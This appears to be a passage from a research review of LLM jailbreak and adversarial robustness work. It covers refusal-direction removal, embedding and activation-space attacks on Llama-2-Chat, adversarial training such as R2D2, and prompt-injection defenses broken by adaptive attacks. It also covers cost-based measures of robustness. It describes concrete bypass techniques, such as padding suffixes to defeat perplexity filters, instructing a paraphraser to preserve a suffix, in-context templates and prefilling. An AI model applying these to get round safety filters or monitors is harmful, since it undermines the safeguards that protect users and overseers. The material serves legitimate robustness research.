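With Meta's system prompt, removing the direction worked less often than GCG on all three models, which is surprising because the attacker can rewrite the model's internals. An internal attack can therefore fail even when the model is able to answer. On the 70-billion-parameter model, removing the direction worked 4.4% of the time. A researcher who saw only that result might have concluded that the model couldn't answer, although GCG's text suffixes got answers to 36% of similar requests.

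One possible reason is that the chat format used to compute the Llama-2 direction had no system prompt, whereas GCG ran its search with one. Arditi and colleagues first suspected the safety instructions in Meta's prompt, but those instructions barely affected edited Qwen models, which still complied with more than 75% of requests. They then tried 12 system prompts on the edited Llama-2-Chat 7B. The attack success rate averaged 30%, and its standard deviation was 23 points, compared with 6 for Qwen 7B. Llama-2-Chat seems to respond unusually strongly to system prompts, possibly through a mechanism that doesn't depend on the deleted direction.

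### Whether refusal has a single direction

The claim in the paper's title has drawn several challenges, and *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two from 2025. It reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. In the second study, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's internal state still represented the request as harmful.

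*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions differ. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do or the user hasn't specified properly. Yet adding any of these directions has much the same effect. The model refuses more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Removing directions has less uniform effects and leaves several components of refusal in place. The proposed explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core, with extra features for each category.

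It's also unclear whether the original direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead, because they compared harmful instructions with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) makes a more targeted comparison, between prompts that each of two newer models refused and prompts it did not refuse.

These disputes are about how refusal works, and they don't weaken the evidence that Llama-2-Chat could still comply. If refusal has several components, the model should still refuse some requests after one direction is deleted, so the success rates above would understate its remaining ability to comply.

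The part of the original paper most relevant to text attacks also has the least evidence, because it tests only one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues chose a suffix that worked well and measured how strongly the refusal direction was present at the last token of 128 harmful prompts. The direction remained strong with a random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless prompts. The eight attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. On Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wang and colleagues saw attention to the suffix rise as GCG succeeded, which is consistent with this result but doesn't connect the rise to a refusal direction.

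### Attacks on the input embeddings

A model doesn't work with tokens directly. It first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the model's weights alone and attacked these numbers. After the embeddings of a harmful request, they placed 1, 5 or 20 extra vectors and adjusted them to make an agreeable opening more likely. If e_t stands for the extra vectors at step t, each step is

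$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{e}\, \mathcal{L}(e_t)\big)$$

where L is the same kind of loss that GCG uses and α is a small step size. The vectors don't have to match any real token. The attack can therefore follow the gradient in small steps at all positions at once, without GCG's shortlists and trial swaps. On average, it needed only nine steps per request to produce the target opening.

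The tests used AdvBench's harmful instructions and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. The researchers checked replies every ten steps over 200 steps. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, the success rates were:

| Attack and count | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors, when the target first appeared | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Separate vectors, any check | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
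| Shared vectors, last step | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Shared vectors, any check | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The 100% success rate counts a request as a success if any of about 20 replies qualifies. The 95.6% rate for shared vectors is more convincing because it counts only one reply per request. A single vector optimized on a quarter of the instructions also worked on 89.7% of the rest at the last step of optimization.

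These results overlap with the prefilling experiments because Schwinn and colleagues generated each reply from the end of the target opening, which gave the model a compliant start as well as the optimized vectors. Even so, the first row shows that 31% to 46% of replies contained a refusal phrase when the target first appeared, compared with about 7% on Vicuna. Llama-2-Chat's safety training evidently had some effect after the opening, and some of GCG's failures may have been late refusals rather than searches that never reached the target.

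The optimized vectors probably drew the answer out of the model rather than putting it there, since the optimization target was only an agreeable opening and contained no answer. Another experiment in the same paper supports this. Other researchers had trained a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, and it answered only 3.6% of a set of questions about them correctly. Embedding attacks raised this to 30.9% at best, counting a question as answered if any of many replies was correct. The ordinary model had scored 34.5% with one reply per question, so the attack restored most of the lost ability to answer but did not exceed the ordinary model's score.

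Success with embeddings still doesn't prove that a text prompt could have done the same. Every token corresponds to one particular embedding, but most embeddings correspond to no token. If V_text is the share of requests that some suffix of n tokens can break, and V_emb the share that some set of n vectors can break, then

$$V_{\text{text}} \le V_{\text{emb}}$$

When V_emb is 100%, V_text can still have any value. Results from editing weights or activations don't determine V_text either, since users can't make those edits by typing. Prefilled openings consist of ordinary tokens, but they are in the model's turn, where users normally can't write.

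The text attacks close this gap, since Zou and colleagues and the EPFL researchers found prompts that worked on most or all of the requests they tested. Those prompts are enough to show that the model was vulnerable. The internal evidence instead helps explain why earlier attacks failed, especially on requests for which no one had yet found a working prompt.

### Where failed and successful prompts end up

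Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared Llama-2-Chat 7B's internal activations under failed and successful text attacks. They recorded the last-layer activation at the final token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then reduced these activations to the two dimensions along which they varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts separated clearly in these two dimensions, which captured 50% of the variation. Most of that 50% was the difference between the two groups.

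Next, they attacked the first 100 AdvBench requests with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They located the resulting prompts on the line from the center of the harmful group (0%) to the center of the harmless group (100%). The unmodified requests sat at 6% on average. The table gives the average position after each attack, calculated from the distances in the paper. The second row is for a modified version of GCG, described below.

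| Attack | Failed prompts | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 50% |
| GCG with a new objective | 64% | 73% |
| AutoDAN | 17% | 49% |
| PAIR | 59% | 68% |

For every attack, the successful prompts had moved further towards the harmless group than the failed ones. The typical failed GCG prompt had barely moved away from the harmful group, as one would expect if the search had stalled early.

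But position alone doesn't decide the outcome, since PAIR's failed prompts had moved further than GCG's successful ones. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues counted unrelated replies as failures, and a prompt that looks harmless enough may get an answer to a different, harmless question. The averages for successful prompts rest on only 6 cases for PAIR and 11 for AutoDAN. Because the last layer feeds directly into the model's next prediction, a position near the harmless group may partly reflect that the model is about to agree, without explaining why.

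Lin and colleagues then turned the measurement into an attack. They kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but replaced its target opening with a new goal, which was to move the prompt as far as possible towards the harmless group. If h(x) is the two-dimensional position of prompt x, x_0 the starting prompt and u a vector of length 1 pointing from the harmful center to the harmless one, the search maximizes

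$$\big(h(x) - h(x_0)\big)^{\top} u$$

This objective doesn't include the reply. On all 520 AdvBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, it raised GCG's success rate from 41% to 69% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 62% on the 13-billion-parameter model. It barely changed AutoDAN's results. Both versions of GCG stopped as soon as the classifier counted a reply as a success, so repeated judging could have inflated both versions' success rates.

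Unlike the embedding attack, this one produced suffixes made of real tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 361 requests with the new objective, while plain GCG succeeded on 213. By the classifier's count, plain GCG therefore failed on at least 148 requests for which a working suffix existed.

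## Other models and defenses that failed under adaptive attack

By the time Meta released Llama-2-Chat, better attacks had already broken many image classifiers that had been considered robust. The same later happened to other language models and to defenses added to them, although some recent models have resisted much of what researchers have tried.

### The precedent in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person but makes a classifier give the wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed they would hold even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the model's gradients useless to attacks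 that follow them, but the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partly.

One of their techniques deals with a defense g that cleans up an image x before the classifier f sees it. If g has no usable gradient, the attacker can exploit the fact that a cleaned image looks much like the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and leave g out of the gradient calculation:

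$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attack still runs the whole defense when it tests an image. It uses the shortcut only to compute the next change to the image.

Athalye and colleagues (2018) also list signs that a defense is merely hiding its gradients. One sign is that gradient-free attacks do better than gradient-based ones. Llama-2-Chat loosely fits this pattern, since random search did far better than GCG, but Meta did nothing to hide the gradients and the random search also had a template. Still, anyone who knew the list had a reason to suspect that GCG's search was weak before concluding that the model was robust.

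Testing improved after 2018, and by 2020 nearly all new defenses came with results against some adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defenses that illustrated different ideas and circumvented all of them. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed only well-known tools. No single attack would have worked on every defense, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defense needs its own adjustments.

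Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns, held up better. One such classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack in the 2018 study, on a task where an undefended model scores 95% on ordinary images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method remains robust in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against types of attack outside its training. Some other defenses mathematically guarantee robustness to changes within a set limit, but an attacker can usually exceed that limit without making a visible change.

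### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues applied adversarial training to a language model, R2D2, which they released with HarmBench. They started from the raw Mistral 7B model and kept a pool of 180 test cases, each with a GCG target. In each of 500 training steps, they drew eight cases from the pool, improved them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trained the model to resist them. If x is the attacked prompt, t the opening that GCG wants and t_ref a fixed refusal, two of the losses were

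$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(t_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first loss made GCG's target less likely, the second made the refusal more likely, and a third, on ordinary conversations, kept the model useful.

GCG succeeded on only about 6% of requests to R2D2, and only the two smaller Llama-2-Chat models had a lower average attack success rate across HarmBench's attacks. Mazeika and colleagues warned that R2D2's training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and suggested that future training might need to include several kinds of attack.

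When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked R2D2, the method that had broken every Llama-2-Chat model mostly failed:

| Attack on R2D2 | Success on 50 requests |
|---|---|
| Main template | 8% |
| Main template, search and self-transfer | 12% |
| In-context template | 90% |
| In-context template and search | 100% |

The attackers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular layout, a request followed by a suffix. So they switched to a template that shows the model an example of a harmful answer to imitate, and changed the target token to match. With the new template alone, R2D2 complied with 45 of the 50 requests, and adding the search made it comply with the other five.

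Different parts of the attack mattered most for the two models. On Llama-2-Chat 7B, the main template achieved nothing alone, and the success came from adding a search with a good starting suffix. On R2D2, changing the template added 82 percentage points, while search added 10 points to the new template and, even with self-transfer, only 4 to the old one. The in-context template was also less effective on Llama-2-Chat. If the EPFL researchers had used their Llama-2 method as a standard test, R2D2 would have appeared to resist 88% of requests.

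Commercial models required other changes to the attack. On GPT-4o, the main template had a 0% success rate, and adding search helped little. A rewritten template succeeded 72% of the time, and search with self-transfer raised this to 100%. Claude 3 Opus did not provide token probabilities, and prompts with suffixes found on GPT-4 never worked on it. But Anthropic's interface allowed prefilling, and attacks that used it reached 100%.

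### Defending against a single word

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether defenses fail because "harmful" is hard to define. They removed the ambiguity by defining a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "purple". They then trained three models, including Llama-2-Chat 7B, to avoid the word, using thousands of questions that invite it. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided it on every test question. But GCG suffixes optimized on just ten questions made the trained models produce it at least 96% of the time.

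Kim and colleagues then added further defenses. They tested each one first with existing GCG suffixes and then with an attack adapted to that defense. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-Chat, converted from the paper's defense success rates:

| Added defense | Existing suffixes | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ten suffixes | 0% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0.4% | 82% |
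| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 98% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 76% |

The attackers used a simple adaptation against each defense. To get past paraphrasing, they instructed the paraphrasing model to copy the suffix unchanged. A perplexity filter rejects text that is improbable under a language model, so they put ordinary prose before the suffix to lower the average perplexity. For adversarial training, they ran GCG again on the newly trained model. Llama-2-Chat was surprisingly resistant to this last attack until they removed the prompt template from the search.

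Making a model produce one word is presumably easier than making it produce a page of harmful instructions, so these rates may overstate how easily the same defenses would fail against real jailbreaks. But the defenders' task was also easier than usual, because they had a perfect definition and no mislabeled training data.

An output filter did solve the problem, since a program can check each reply for the word "purple" and withhold any that contain it. A filter for real harms can work only as well as it defines harm. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to filter Llama-2-Chat's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64%.

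### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses. They chose from four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Most of the defenses target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model is processing for someone else. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

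| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
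| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the model's actions with those in a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of these defenses had originally reported success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks.

Only the RPO and Circuit Breakers results come from jailbreak tests, so the study is less direct evidence about models like Llama-2-Chat than the total of 12 suggests. The Circuit Breakers result has separate support. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% by making three changes to the embedding attack that the defense's inventors had used.

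On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans, because a test counted as broken if any of them succeeded, but it shows that attacks existed in the 31% of cases where the search found none.

Carlini co-wrote all three surveys (2018, 2020 and 2025), so they are not fully independent. Researchers who want to show that testing is poor may also choose defenses that look breakable. Both points affect what share of all defenses one should expect to fail, but they don't cast doubt on the individual breaks, which other people can check.

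### Newer models and partial successes

Recent results are more mixed. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reran the EPFL attack on newer models and compared it with a search that needs only the model's text output. This search also changes a suffix at random, but it asks the target model which of two prompts is more likely to get a compliant reply instead of reading a probability. The paper used the same 50 AdvBench requests as the EPFL researchers.

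| Model | Before search | Search with log-probabilities | Text-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% |

On GPT-4.1 mini, the EPFL method failed on 44% of requests. The last column implies that nearly all of those requests were breakable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that optimizing for an agreeable first word triggers the model's defenses. The 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest partial failure, but the search had a limit of 200 queries per request, and the researchers did little tuning for individual models.

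Comparisons of jailbreak attacks now routinely include the EPFL attack. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, it averages 58% across models, the third-highest score. If evaluators don't change the attack when it fails, it is no longer adaptive in its designers' sense, and we would expect it to score well below 100%.

A low average attack success rate can still hide a serious weakness, as it did for Llama-2-Chat in HarmBench. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average success rate of 9%. Half of the attacks never worked, but one that disguises the request as a multi-step puzzle succeeded 82% of the time.

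Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. These are the success rates:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
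| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, although Franco also used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain part of the difference. He calls TAP adaptive because it rewrites its prompts in response to refusals. But nobody redesigned TAP for these models, so it is a fixed attack by the EPFL researchers' definition. The figures in the table are therefore lower bounds on how often the models can be jailbroken, like HarmBench's figures for Llama-2-Chat.

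### Proof of robustness or cost of attack

Because so many defenses have been broken, some researchers give little weight to a low attack success rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues hold that any rate below 100% is open to question without a mathematical proof. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also don't consider a defense secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. If a cluster of processors can break it in a day, they argue, it shouldn't be compared to encryption, because breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has.

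Adaptive attacks in three surveys, from 2018, 2020 and 2025, at least partly broke 32 of the 34 defenses tested. The other two defenses both used adversarial training.

Others think a defense can be worth having even if it can be broken. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of safeguards, including separate checks on the prompt, the model's reasoning and its reply, so that one layer can stop what another misses. Even Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited", since they block unsophisticated attackers.

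Some of the best evidence for this side comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who write that a perplexity filter would stop the suffixes in their own attack fairly easily, and that a developer could block templates like theirs. They see more promise in methods that detect harmful output, because recognizing a harmful answer seems easier than anticipating every prompt that could produce one.

They also tried their unmodified attack on Llama-2-Chat 7B with SmoothLLM, a defense that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt, and the attack failed. They expect that breaking SmoothLLM would take a new adaptive attack, which they left to future work. They consider the defense impractical because it slows the model more than tenfold and can't display a reply while the model is writing it. By their own standard, this failure is not evidence that SmoothLLM is secure. But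 someone who downloaded their attack and ran it unchanged would also have failed, and would have had to do original research to get further.

How long a filter delays attackers depends on how hard it is to adapt to. Simple checks on the prompt seem to delay them only briefly. Boreiko and colleagues got past a filter for rare token pairs by adding one condition to the random search, and Kim and colleagues got past a perplexity filter by adding ordinary sentences.

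Monitoring has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies look for long runs of similar queries. This should easily reveal a full random search, which uses up to 10,000 nearly identical prompts, but their own text-only search is harder to spot because it averaged only 5 to 79 queries per request, depending on the model.

Filters and monitoring do little to protect Llama-2-Chat itself, since anyone can run the published model without them. The argument that defenses help by making attacks take more effort is much stronger for a model that people can reach only through a company's servers. Even there, only one attacker may have to make that effort, if that person publishes a prompt that works on many requests and the company is slow to block it.

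### Measuring robustness in hours and dollars

By 2026, evaluators often reported how much effort breaking a model took, as well as how often attacks succeeded. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

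The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the AI Security Institute's red team says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes improvements in robustness to developers' effort and investment rather than to the models becoming more capable. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In February 2026 the institute also announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

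The time experts take to jailbreak a model has the same weakness as a low attack success rate (ASR). If experts take six hours, a better method might take ten minutes. The reported time is an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs, but a developer needs a lower limit to claim security.

Timm and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, estimate a price instead. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, along with 500 that experts had assembled. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost of finding one by random search is

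$$\text{cost} = \frac{c}{q}$$

where c is the cost of testing one combination and q is the share of combinations that work.

In July 2026, 63 of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 per universal jailbreak, and 18 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. Of the experts' 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 1,000 random tries, the chance q that a random combination works on either model is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker using this method should expect to need more than 300 tries, if it works at all.

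That limit applies only to this method. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that search against the live model, naming GCG as an example, and they say that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee security. Their result for Fable 5 is also compatible with the 5% that Franco reports for TAP on the same model, because TAP writes a new prompt for each request, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area.
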